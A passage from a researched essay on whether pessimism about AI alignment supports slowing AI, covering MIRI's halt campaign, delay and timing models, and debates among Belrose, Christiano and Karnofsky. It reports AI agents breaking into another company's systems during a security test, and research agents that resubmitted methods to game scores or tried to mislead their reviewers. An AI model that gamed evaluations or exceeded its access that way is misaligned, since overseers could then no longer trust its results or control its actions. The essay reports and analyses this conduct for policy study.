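If governments were unwilling to impose a halt, MIRI's fallback was an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if officials later decided they had to. In May 2024 MIRI said it would consist of international controls on computing power and quick procedures for using them. Governments could begin building one without first agreeing that AI will kill everyone, which makes it much easier to propose than a halt.

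Officials with the means to stop AI development would still have to use them in time. MIRI declined to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because it thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst ones, it would be too late. If so, officials would have to act on weaker evidence, and having the means to stop would not settle whether that evidence was good enough.

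Soares and Yudkowsky did not want people to spend a halt working on alignment, at least at first. According to a note to the January 2024 announcement, they thought humanity should not attempt the problem at its current level of intelligence. They wanted to enhance human intelligence, for example by "uploading" (copying a person's brain into software), and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope for technical work.

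Soares also thought this would make a halt easier to manage. Officials might struggle to decide when it was safe to resume building AI, whereas enhancement has clearer signs of success and lower risks. MIRI did not want a permanent ban, and said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built a superintelligence.

Readers disagreed about how quickly enhancement could work. One thought that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades or generations, and that neither gene editing nor uploading was feasible in the next few decades. Another replied that scientists already knew enough genetic variants to raise an embryo's IQ by about 30 points, though the gain in an adult would probably be much smaller. Even if so, the children would need about twenty years to grow up and become researchers, more than twice the median time to AGI forecast in MIRI's poll. The plan therefore depends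 on a long halt or a much faster way to enhance adults.

Uploading might also recreate the problem it is supposed to solve. One reader pointed out that after much faster thinking and many modifications, an uploaded mind would itself be a superintelligence and might no longer resemble the original person. Another objected that whoever owned the computer would have absolute power over the person running on it. When readers asked why MIRI did not invest in enhancement, someone replied that it would probably make more sense for MIRI to encourage others to do this work.

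### Objections from a colleague and from readers

The notes to the announcement also include a dissent by "Lisa" (Lisa Thiergart, a computer scientist MIRI had recently hired to manage its research). She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a push for regulation in the short term, but thought research was its greater strength in the longer run. She wanted more empirical staff, and technical work on questions such as how regulators could measure whether an AI system is safe.

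Thiergart also disagreed about the audience. She thought government scientists, regulators and decision makers at AI companies lacked strong technical arguments, and that MIRI was well placed to supply them. She expected such arguments to achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public, and did not count on much regulatory success within one to three years. MIRI's reputation as a research group helped it with officials. In his *Written statement* to the Senate forum, Bourgon (2023) introduced MIRI as a nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

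In spring 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team, starting with Thiergart and another researcher, Peter Barnett. According to Stewart, the team would look for weaknesses in AI companies' own safety rules, study alternative standards and advise policymakers. This was close to the work Thiergart had asked for, but MIRI still put policy and public communication ahead of research.

Some people outside MIRI worried about how its decision would affect other researchers. One reader of MIRI's announcement wrote that its "giving up" had severely demoralised young people who might have helped solve alignment. Another answered that people should do what they think will work, rather than pretend to believe in a plan so that others will try it. The second reader had also found the decision demoralising, but intended to keep working on the problem.

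One reader objected in more detail that MIRI had concluded too much from a small number of attempts. The reader guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar ideas. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time. Einstein made rapid progress by dropping that idea. The reader thought alignment might also look hopeless until somebody found better concepts, perhaps within ten years, and wanted more people to try unusual approaches.

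The example shows that slow progress is weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable. It gives less reason to expect a solution within a particular decade, because historians remember the problems that somebody eventually solved. The worry about discouragement is hard to test. Nobody in the discussion had counted how many people left technical research or never started, and MIRI's own research had been shrinking for about three years. But the concern resembles Critch's warning about coordination. If enough people believe that alignment is hopeless, fewer will work on it, and the belief becomes more likely to come true.

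Going public also meant that MIRI had more to lose if it was wrong. One critic feared that if alignment appeared to make progress in the next few years, whether or not it really had, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Everyone else who wanted a pause might suffer by association. Someone replied that this was a reason for candour, because people ought to trust MIRI less on other subjects if it turned out to be wrong about alignment.

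### The communications plan

MIRI published its communications plan in May 2024. Gretta Duleba, who led the communications team, wrote that the aim was to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, not just shift it. The main audience was policymakers, but the team also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with national security experience, and the voters politicians need to please.

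Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She replied that many other groups were already looking for compromises, and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. She thought politicians would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their children. Alexander and Grace had suggested that even badly designed rules could slow AI down. But MIRI thought only a worldwide shutdown would prevent extinction, so a series of compromises could still leave everyone dead.

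MIRI's blunt language makes its position clear but does not help people judge whether it is right. In the LessWrong replies to the plan, one reader who put the risk below 20% complained that MIRI's arguments were informal and yielded few predictions that could be checked before a disaster, and thought it premature to shut down a field on this basis. Others answered that an outcome is sometimes easier to predict than the path to it. For example, chemists can often predict the stable state in which a reaction will end, even though the unstable states along the way are hard to observe. The first reader accepted this example because theory and experiment both show that chemicals settle into an equilibrium, but had seen no convincing argument that AGI would lead to any particular predictable end state.

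The plan took time to carry out. MIRI's communications team began 2024 with two people. In December MIRI (2024) called a catastrophe on the scale of extinction "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended research on the most advanced AI, but its end-of-year update gave few details of what it had done in response. When readers complained, MIRI admitted that its public output that year had been quite small, and staff explained that they had spent much of their time hiring, setting up teams and preparing long projects. MIRI also did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would fund political work.

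### The book, the draft treaty and the search for results

The largest of these projects was the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that anyone who builds a superintelligence with something like current methods will kill everyone on Earth. The book became a New York Times bestseller, but MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than sales brought in. At the end of that year, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million.

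The governance team worked on what a halt would involve. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a treaty that would stop AI from becoming dangerously more capable while letting people keep using existing, safe systems. In another paper, the team compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and judged that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. People who asked in 2022 what a ban would say had no specific proposal to examine. The draft treaty gives officials one, though they may still be unwilling to sign it.

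MIRI said its goal was a world that understands the danger and responds adequately, not media coverage. By late 2025 it saw promising signs. Members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and conversations with policymakers seemed more productive than a year earlier. MIRI did not know how much of this would turn into action, and still wanted to hire somebody to measure which messages worked. One employee, speaking personally, called the book a "slam dunk" but said an ambitious research project from 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. The book is easier to call a success at this stage because it has attracted attention, whereas people judged the research by whether it solved the problem.

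By June 2026 MIRI was also trying to reach people who did not yet care about extinction. Its newsletter for that month, *Announcing* (2026), introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hoped that readers who came for these subjects would become more willing to consider the long-term risks. It had also published an article in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, in which it asked the United States to lead the way to a global halt.

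The same newsletter reported mixed political news. Senator Bernie Sanders had held a public forum on the threat in April, where he said there had been "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. In June Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop development of the most advanced AI, so that society and alignment research could catch up. That ability is close to MIRI's off switch, though Anthropic was not yet asking anyone to use it. MIRI urged its supporters to ask their political representatives for an international halt.

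In autumn 2026 MIRI wrote that the global conversation on AI had begun. It cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Much of this pressure came from inside the AI industry, and Thiergart had expected persuasion to achieve more there than through regulation. But there is no good evidence of how much MIRI contributed to the pressure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, the United States and China began a dialogue on AI that September, and six AI companies signed an accord with the White House. Neither step commits anyone to the halt that MIRI wants.

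## Does "alignment will not be solved in time" imply "slow AI down"?

Yudkowsky expected alignment to fail for years before he asked anyone to stop building AI, so something besides that expectation has to support the demand. Written out in full, the argument for slowing AI has six premises:

1. At the present pace, researchers will not solve alignment before someone builds AI able to cause a catastrophe.
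2. Such an AI, if unaligned, would cause one.
3. Deliberate effort can delay it.
4. People would use the extra time well enough to improve the outcome.
5. The side effects of the delay would not cancel this gain.
6. The same effort would not do more good elsewhere.

If all six premises are true, people who want to prevent the catastrophe should put effort into slowing AI. Technical pessimism is the first premise, and the texts of 2022 nearly always combined it with the second. It also lends some support to the sixth, because someone who expects alignment research to fail has less reason to prefer it to slowing AI. But someone can be sure that alignment will fail without knowing whether anyone can delay AI, what researchers would do with the extra time, or what the downsides of a delay would be.

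One can also argue for slowing AI without being pessimistic about alignment. Koppel's objection to even a 1% risk of extinction, for example, would still apply if alignment research were going well.

### How much a short delay adds

A simple model shows why the degree of pessimism matters. It is an illustration and comes from none of the works discussed here. Suppose researchers solve alignment at a constant rate r per year, and dangerous AI arrives in T years. The chance that they solve it in time is 1 − e^(−rT). A delay of d years raises this chance by

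e^(−rT) × (1 − e^(−rd)).

The first factor is the chance that the problem is still unsolved when dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived. The second is the chance that researchers then solve it during the delay. With dangerous AI ten years away, the results are:

| Rate r | Chance of success with no delay | With 2 more years | Gain from 2 years | With 30 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 0.4 points | almost 100% |
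| 0.1 | 63.2% | 69.9% | 6.7 points | 98.2% |
| 0.005 | 4.9% | 5.8% | 0.9 points | 18.1% |

A two-year delay adds little to the chance of success at the highest rate, because researchers have almost certainly finished before it begins, or at the lowest, because they are unlikely to achieve in two years what they could not achieve in ten. It adds most when r is about 0.09, which gives alignment a 60% chance of success without any delay. A short pause should therefore seem most valuable to people who think the outcome could go either way.

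The longer the delay, the more pessimistic the people it helps most. A 30-year delay raises the chance of success most for someone who gives alignment a 37% chance on the present schedule. At a rate of 0.005, researchers need about 139 years from now to have an even chance of success. Someone that pessimistic should want either a very long halt or a way to change the rate itself, such as the human enhancement that Soares and Yudkowsky proposed. This result fits Yudkowsky's complaint that six months was far too short.

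Few people know which row of the table is correct. Someone who thinks the three rates equally likely should expect a two-year delay to add about 2.7 points, with more than four-fifths of that coming from the middle row. They can support a short pause without believing that alignment is nearly hopeless, and if they came to believe that, they should expect the pause to help less.

The model assumes that alignment has a solution, that people could recognise it, and that whoever builds the dangerous AI will use it. It also assumes that every year of research is equally productive, although researchers may learn more from stronger systems or need to finish one stage of the work before starting the next. Finally, it assumes that the delay is certain to happen and has no downsides.

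### Can anyone delay AI?

AI companies interrupted their own training in 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards. Because this stop depended on a condition, it was closer to a halt than to a pause, though OpenAI itself would decide when it had met the condition.

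These decisions show that a leading company can stop when it is frightened enough, but each followed trouble with the company's own systems, so they do not show that campaigners can make one stop. The pauses were also brief. In the middle row of the table, a two-week pause would have added only 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success, even if every developer in the world had joined and dangerous AI had been delayed by the full two weeks.

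In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) wrote that a leading developer could use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. It could pause in this way without a regulator, but only until a rival caught up, unless the rival agreed to stop too, which it might do if it saw strong enough evidence of danger. Bostrom put current leads at a few months.

Governments could gain more time, but by autumn 2026 they had not tried to. Neither the US-China dialogue nor the White House accord with six AI companies limited training. Bostrom suggested a modest agreement for a case in which American and Chinese projects are equally advanced and close to building something dangerous. Both countries would pause large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that the biggest data centres were idle.

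The best evidence that people can delay a technology for years still comes from other fields, where delays often happen without a treaty. Grace guessed that research-ethics procedures and European data rules had taken up more than half the effort of running one of her surveys, though she was not sure she had understood the rules correctly. Those rules were not meant to stop surveys. Ordinary regulation might delay AI developers by a year or two in the same way, but it is unlikely to produce the century of delay needed in the most pessimistic row of the table.

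### Would researchers use the time well?

Bostrom thought the value of a pause depends heavily on when it happens. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once developers have a system that is ready to use, researchers can test it directly and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expected very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. He advised moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before releasing it widely.

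This advice assumes that developers will know when they have reached the right point to pause and will still be in control. Yudkowsky thought they might pass a critical line without noticing, in which case a pause saved for the most productive time would come too late. A developer that waits until the last moment also has to stop just when its rivals are most tempted to go on.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) gives some direct evidence about how fast alignment work can go. In the study, AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception and a tendency to give in to users' mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, apply it to a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a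 score based on three to five public tests. A method scored zero unless it improved the model on every test, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

For all ten faults, the method with the highest score also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on each one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers paid the people $150 an hour.

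The comparison favors the agents because they could try a method, see the result and try again, while the people could not revise their proposals. Each agent result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues did not treat the comparison as a direct contest, and suggested that agents could search for promising methods while people chose the tests and refined the results.

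In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. The stronger model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

This is some evidence against the first premise, since cheap automated work may speed up researchers' progress. It is also evidence for the fourth, because even a pause of a few weeks would leave time for many experiments. But the agents were improving their scores on an existing test, and nobody has a test for a fault that appears only in systems stronger than any yet built. Chen and colleagues also warned that some faults may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days. Experiments on those faults would be much slower, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

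Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. The researchers acknowledged that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

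*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues, describes how automated alignment research could go wrong even if the AI agents doing it are honest. Much of alignment research consists of vague questions with no agreed way to check the answers. The agents and the people supervising them might miss the same systematic errors, leaving the developers confident that a dangerous system was safe. If the agents openly failed to find a solution, the developers would at least know about the danger. A halt that lasts until experts are satisfied is particularly vulnerable, because a convincing mistake would end it.

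Automation also complicates the delay model, which assumes a fixed rate of progress. If AI agents do most of the research, halting AI development stops those agents from improving, so delay may slow the research. Governments could reduce this effect by letting people keep using existing systems, as MIRI's draft treaty would, but alignment work that needs stronger agents would still have to wait.

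### What waiting costs

The delay model leaves out deaths during the extra years. Bostrom put deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 124 million over two years. If aligned superintelligence could prevent nearly all of them, and alignment would have succeeded without the delay, then delaying would lead to a large number of avoidable deaths.

To compare roughly, suppose we start with eight billion people, and that success saves everyone alive at the time and failure kills them all. At a rate of 0.5, a two-year delay reduces the expected number saved by about 90 million. At 0.1 it increases the number by about 450 million, and at 0.005 by about 70 million. The deaths during the delay outweigh the gain from a higher chance of success only for the optimist. For the deep pessimist, those deaths reduce the expected number saved only slightly, because the people who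 die had little chance of being saved anyway.

Bostrom's own calculations are more favourable to speed. He started with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People now alive have an average of 40 years left without it. He supposed that superintelligence could let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy young adult, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone, so it does for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

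He then allowed the risk to fall while people waited. If p is the risk now, s is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to wait is

(1/s) × ln[p(m₀ + s) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or no time at all if this is negative. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives the following waits:

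| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 80% | Starting risk 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 10% | 14 years | 16 years |
| 3% | 20 years | 27 years |
| 1% | 14 years | 36 years |
| 0.1% | launch now | 58 years |

At a starting risk of 80%, the best wait before launch is shorter if safety progress is either very fast or very slow. When progress is very slow, waiting hardly improves the 20% chance of survival, and people die in the meantime. But at a starting risk of 99%, there is almost nothing to gain from launching now, so slow progress makes the best wait longer. Pessimists who agree that alignment research is going badly can therefore disagree about delay because they differ on how likely people are to survive an unaligned AI.

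This does not bring Bostrom close to Yudkowsky. After the 58-year wait in the last row, the formula favours launching at a risk of 93%, because in each further year of waiting, people would lose more expected life to ordinary deaths than they would gain from the slow fall in risk. The formula counts only the interests of people who already exist. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he wrote that he had left out an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which might never get done. In a comment under the post, someone who appears to be Bostrom declined to claim that counting only existing people was the correct view.

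If future generations count, waiting does much less harm, and its main downside is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) centres on this trade-off. Humanity should wait as long as another year raises the odds of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other dangers lower them. If those dangers amount to 0.1% a year, the best launch date under the delay model above is about 12 years from now at a rate of 0.5, 46 years at 0.1, and 358 years at 0.005.

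Binder was still surprised that a risk of a few percent could so easily be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also thought selfish developers who value their own survival would accept larger risks. Better safety techniques might lead such developers to launch sooner, so progress during a delay would not always make the world safer.

Economic growth is a weaker reason to hurry. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagined an AI that makes people 10% richer each year they use it but also carries a yearly risk of extinction. He estimated that a year of life for an average American is worth about six times their annual consumption. In his model, people should keep using the AI while this multiple is below the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the risk is 2%, that ratio is 5, so they should stop at once. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, so they should continue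 until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Under one standard assumption, called log utility, people continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, they stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. Jones said that he made up his figures for the yearly risk.

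The result changes if AI also lengthens lives, because the gain and the loss are then both in years of life. In later slides, Jones (2025) reported that even very cautious people would accept a 25% risk if AI halved death rates. These models are fragile, however. Tom Houlden extended Jones's work to cover pauses in *The AI Dilemma*, but added a correction in August 2025 because his code had failed to find the true optimum. With the corrected code, a pause was optimal in some cases.

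Waiting can also go wrong in ways that none of these formulas include. Besides an overhang, Bostrom's list of dangers included:

- a pause that comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people less willing to stop later;
- warnings that nobody heeds and no disaster follows, so that people stop listening;
- an exemption for national security, which moves the work into secret military projects;
- enforcement so strict that it makes governments more totalitarian;
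- a temporary stop that becomes permanent, so that nobody ever receives the benefits.

Bostrom gave no probabilities for these outcomes, and noted that a failed campaign for a pause might still bring more money for safety research. How bad the outcomes are depends partly on how pessimistic one is about AI. Someone who expects AI to cure ageing would see a permanent ban as a terrible loss, but someone who is sure it will kill everyone would be relieved. Secret military projects are bad on either view, and perhaps worst for the pessimist, who would expect the same lethal system to be built with less outside scrutiny.

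Bostrom insisted that his results did not by themselves support any particular policy, but some readers still took them as an argument for speed. Olle Häggström called that position abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. At 58, he was older than most of the people in Bostrom's calculation, who have 40 years left on average. Older people should prefer an earlier launch if they think only of their own lifespan, but Häggström worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65.

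### Would the same effort do more elsewhere?

In the delay model, success depends only on the rate of alignment research, r, multiplied by the time available, T. If there are ten years available, a two-year delay therefore has the same effect as making alignment research 20% faster, however slow that research is. A pessimist still has to ask which of the two is easier to achieve.

Whether pessimism about alignment implies slowing AI down depends on why alignment progress is slow. If few people have worked on the problem, doubling their number might be fairly cheap and might nearly double the rate of progress. If capable people have tried hard and found no way forward, more of the same work may add almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute gave the first explanation, and Yudkowsky gave something close to the second. So no single probability can answer Harth's question about how low alignment's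 chances must fall before other approaches are worth trying.

Society as a whole may be able to afford both. In the United States, officials value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than average annual economic output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) used a model based on this reasoning and found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $850 per American) on reducing the risk from AI was justified in most cases, even with no weight on future generations. The main exceptions were cases where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

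Technical pessimism pushes this result in both directions, because it raises the estimated risk and lowers the estimated effect of spending money to reduce it. Jones assumed that someone would build advanced AI, and did not compare research with a campaign to delay it. But if governments should be spending hundreds of billions of dollars, a lack of money is a poor reason to choose between research and delay. The choice is harder for a small organisation like MIRI, because its staff have limited time.

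Time and labour are not always interchangeable either, as Toby Ord discussed in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Some research has to proceed in stages, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. If alignment needs ten stages of a year each, hiring twice as many people will not finish it in five years, and only an earlier start or a later deadline will help. Ord was less certain of this than of his other points. Examples from business suggested to him that such work needs to start only a couple of years early.

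Ord also argued that work on a distant danger is easily wasted because people cannot yet see which problems will matter. He thought specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later. Money, skills, political influence and new supporters keep their value whatever the problem turns out to be, so it makes sense to build them up first. On this reasoning, campaigners should build support for slowing AI well before a pause is most useful, and researchers should do much of the detailed safety work when the danger is close.

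When Ord wrote this, he thought most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Anyone who now expects dangerous AI within ten years has much less reason to postpone technical work. They would also be starting late on building political support, but that support is worth more if it succeeds in delaying AI. At a rate of 0.1, a two-year delay adds 11 points if dangerous AI is 5 years away and only 0.9 points if it is 30 years away.

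Ord's *Broad Timelines* argued that, since nobody knows which it will be, people should plan for a wide range of dates and treat their efforts as a shared portfolio. The approaches in such a portfolio can help one another. A reader of Harth's *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* pointed out that political progress can give technical work more time, and that technical progress can make the political task easier.

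They can also interfere with one another. Another reader thought that if alignment is very hard, the world may need a global system to police AI research. If alignment is fairly easy and AI improves gradually, the better plan is to steer developers towards safer kinds of AI. That plan requires developers to cooperate with safety researchers, and a campaign to shut the developers down could make them less willing to do so.

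## Do views on slowing AI track views on how hard alignment is?

People's views on slowing AI should follow their views on alignment if very hard alignment requires policing AI research and fairly easy alignment requires only steering developers. This is roughly true at the extremes. Yudkowsky expects alignment to fail and wants a worldwide halt, while Nora Belrose, who thought alignment was going well, opposed even a pause. But most of Belrose's reasons would still have applied if she had changed her mind about alignment, and the two views are less closely linked among people with less extreme positions.

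### Belrose's case against a pause

In September 2023, members of the Effective Altruism Forum held a week-long debate about pausing AI. Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) argued that alignment is easier than pessimists think, and also made several arguments about the side effects of a pause.

Belrose began her case for optimism by pointing out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently used human ratings to turn unruly language models into helpful assistants. Users could still trick GPT-4 into giving harmful answers, but she did not count this as a failure of alignment, because a human assistant who sincerely tries to do what you want is aligned with you even if a swindler can fool them. By that standard, she found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much more aligned.

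Belrose expected later systems to go the same way because neural networks are "white boxes". Developers can read and change every number inside an AI, whereas parents and animal trainers cannot see or edit the brain they are trying to shape. She argued that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would almost surely weaken the plan, because the plan would not improve the AI's ratings.

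A reader answered that many tests reward planning and gathering knowledge, and that a system very good at both might conclude that killing everyone would be useful. The reader thought researchers could not, with the tools of 2023, tell a system that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in conditions like those of its training. Belrose agreed that this was the open question, but thought language models were strong evidence that good behaviour carries over to new situations. She and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed about what we can learn about strong systems from weak ones, as the participants in his 2021 chat had.

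Her objections to the side effects of a pause do not need this optimism:

- Most proposals left out research on chips, so she expected a large overhang. If chips kept doubling in performance for their price every 2.5 years, they would be 16 times better after ten years and 256 times better after twenty. Belrose thought almost all the risk of a misalignment catastrophe came from sudden jumps in ability, which an overhang makes more likely.
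- Countries outside the pause would attract the least cautious researchers, and illegal laboratories inside it could rent computers abroad.
- An authority strong enough to enforce a pause everywhere might become a permanent global tyranny.

A pessimist can accept every item on this list. The first should worry a pessimist more than an optimist, because a sudden jump is most dangerous if alignment is hard. Belrose later added a note to the top of the essay saying that she opposed a pause for two separate reasons. She doubted that anyone could establish a global pause that achieved its advocates' goals, and she thought that enforcing one would do more harm than good. Neither reason is a claim that alignment is easy. As a pessimist, she would still have doubted that a pause was feasible, but she would have had to weigh tyranny against a greater risk of extinction.

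Belrose also drew a different lesson from MIRI's failed research. MIRI took the failure as a sign of how hard alignment is, while she blamed the lack of AI systems to test ideas on. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and she thought their theories were of little use and sometimes misleading. She called this period the last "pause" and expected similar stagnation if governments confined researchers to systems no stronger than GPT-4.

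Another participant in the debate wrote that becoming much more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change their opinion of a pause, because they cared about whether a pause would lead to a better result than carrying on. That is a reasonable test, but how much a pause can improve the result depends partly on how hard alignment is. In the delay model, a short pause adds little for either a strong optimist or a deep pessimist, so the two could agree that it is not worth much despite their opposing views on alignment.

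### Christiano and Karnofsky

Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list, *AGI ruin*, the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that many alignment projects made no progress on the key difficulties. He also agreed that getting everyone not to build powerful AI was a difficult policy problem, since countries had often failed to cooperate even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker. In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to such a challenge, and the response to Covid-19 had made him less confident.

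Christiano thought Yudkowsky often confused the claim that developers have to get alignment right on the first attempt that matters with the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments before then. Christiano accepted only the first claim. He thought researchers could, for example, study deceptive behaviour in weaker systems, and he expected AI to speed up alignment research considerably before it became catastrophically dangerous.

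Christiano also thought Yudkowsky relied too much on MIRI's experience. MIRI had failed to find a precise formula for corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it. But he argued that few people had worked in the whole field, and that MIRI would probably have failed at most problems that established sciences routinely solve. "We mostly don't know how hard the problem is", he wrote, adding that it might well be very hard.

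The two also disagreed about politics. Many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts required a laboratory to gain overwhelming power and use it for something limited, such as restricting access to powerful computers. Christiano pointed out that governments would correctly see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence. He thought that anyone who preferred this route to ordinary political influence would need to be extremely confident about how politics works. A restriction won by political means would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival.

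In June 2022, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about alignment than Christiano and also more dismissive of policy. Christiano was not campaigning to slow AI, but his views were more compatible with slowing it than Yudkowsky's were.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said he was unsure how hard alignment would be. Early in 2023 he argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. He thought aligning AI of roughly human ability might turn out to be trivial or extremely hard, and that fairly simple precautions might work, such as training some AI systems to look for faults in others. He thought humanity's chances were in the range where every small improvement helps, whereas Yudkowsky thought they were so poor that only large improvements would make a visible difference.

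Karnofsky still wanted a more sweeping pause than the one in the open letter. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similar, at between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon using roughly the methods of the time. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, governments would stop work on more capable general AI, on the chips most useful for training it, and on algorithms that could significantly advance it. They would let developers take a further step only when it was clear how to do so with negligible risk of catastrophe, and then stop them again. He thought this process could plausibly take decades.

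That position is close to the halt MIRI wanted, even though Karnofsky thought alignment might turn out to be easy. He had not held the position a few years earlier. He adopted it because AI had become advanced enough for researchers to learn a great deal from it, and because he could no longer rule out that a modestly larger system would be dangerous. He also worried that someone could steal a system and that others could then make it more capable. None of these reasons implies that he had come to think alignment was harder.

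He was much less sure about the pauses that governments might actually impose, and his worries overlapped with Belrose's. Researchers might move to countries without a pause, progress might jump when the pause ended, and the most cautious people might leave the field to the least cautious. He thought an American law against training runs above the current scale would probably be good if it had broad public support and no fixed end date, even if other countries had not yet joined. He thought a poorly enforced executive order that the next president would probably cancel would be bad. He held both opinions with little confidence.

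Belrose and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about an ideal worldwide pause. Karnofsky would have welcomed one, but Belrose thought the institutions needed to enforce it would be too dangerous. Their views on weak or partial pauses were closer, even though they disagreed about alignment.

### Stopping only when a test says so

Karnofsky supported what AI companies call responsible scaling policies as a compromise. Under such a policy, a company agrees in advance that if it makes certain findings about its systems, it will stop until it has adequate protection. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

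Another contributor to the September debate described how such a rule might work. Testers would check whether an AI could copy itself and keep running without human help. If it could do 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability, the company would have to stop making it more capable, and could continue only after producing enough evidence that the danger would not arise.

The contributor expected this to work better than an immediate pause, partly because researchers would learn more from a later stop, as Bostrom also argued. The evidence of danger would also be clearer by then, which might make people willing to wait longer. Companies would not have to give up anything they were already doing, and few people object to the principle that nobody should build a very dangerous AI. The contributor still thought the best outcome would be a permanent worldwide ban, perhaps alongside one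 closely monitored government project, and set this aside only because it seemed unrealistic.

People can support a conditional stop whatever they think about alignment. A pessimist expects companies to fail the test soon and have trouble ever restarting, while an optimist expects stops to be rare and short. Karnofsky saw this as an advantage. A coalition for stopping immediately would be small, because some people thought the risks were far-fetched and others thought further progress would help researchers deal with them. He hoped many of these people would at least agree that some findings would justify a stop.

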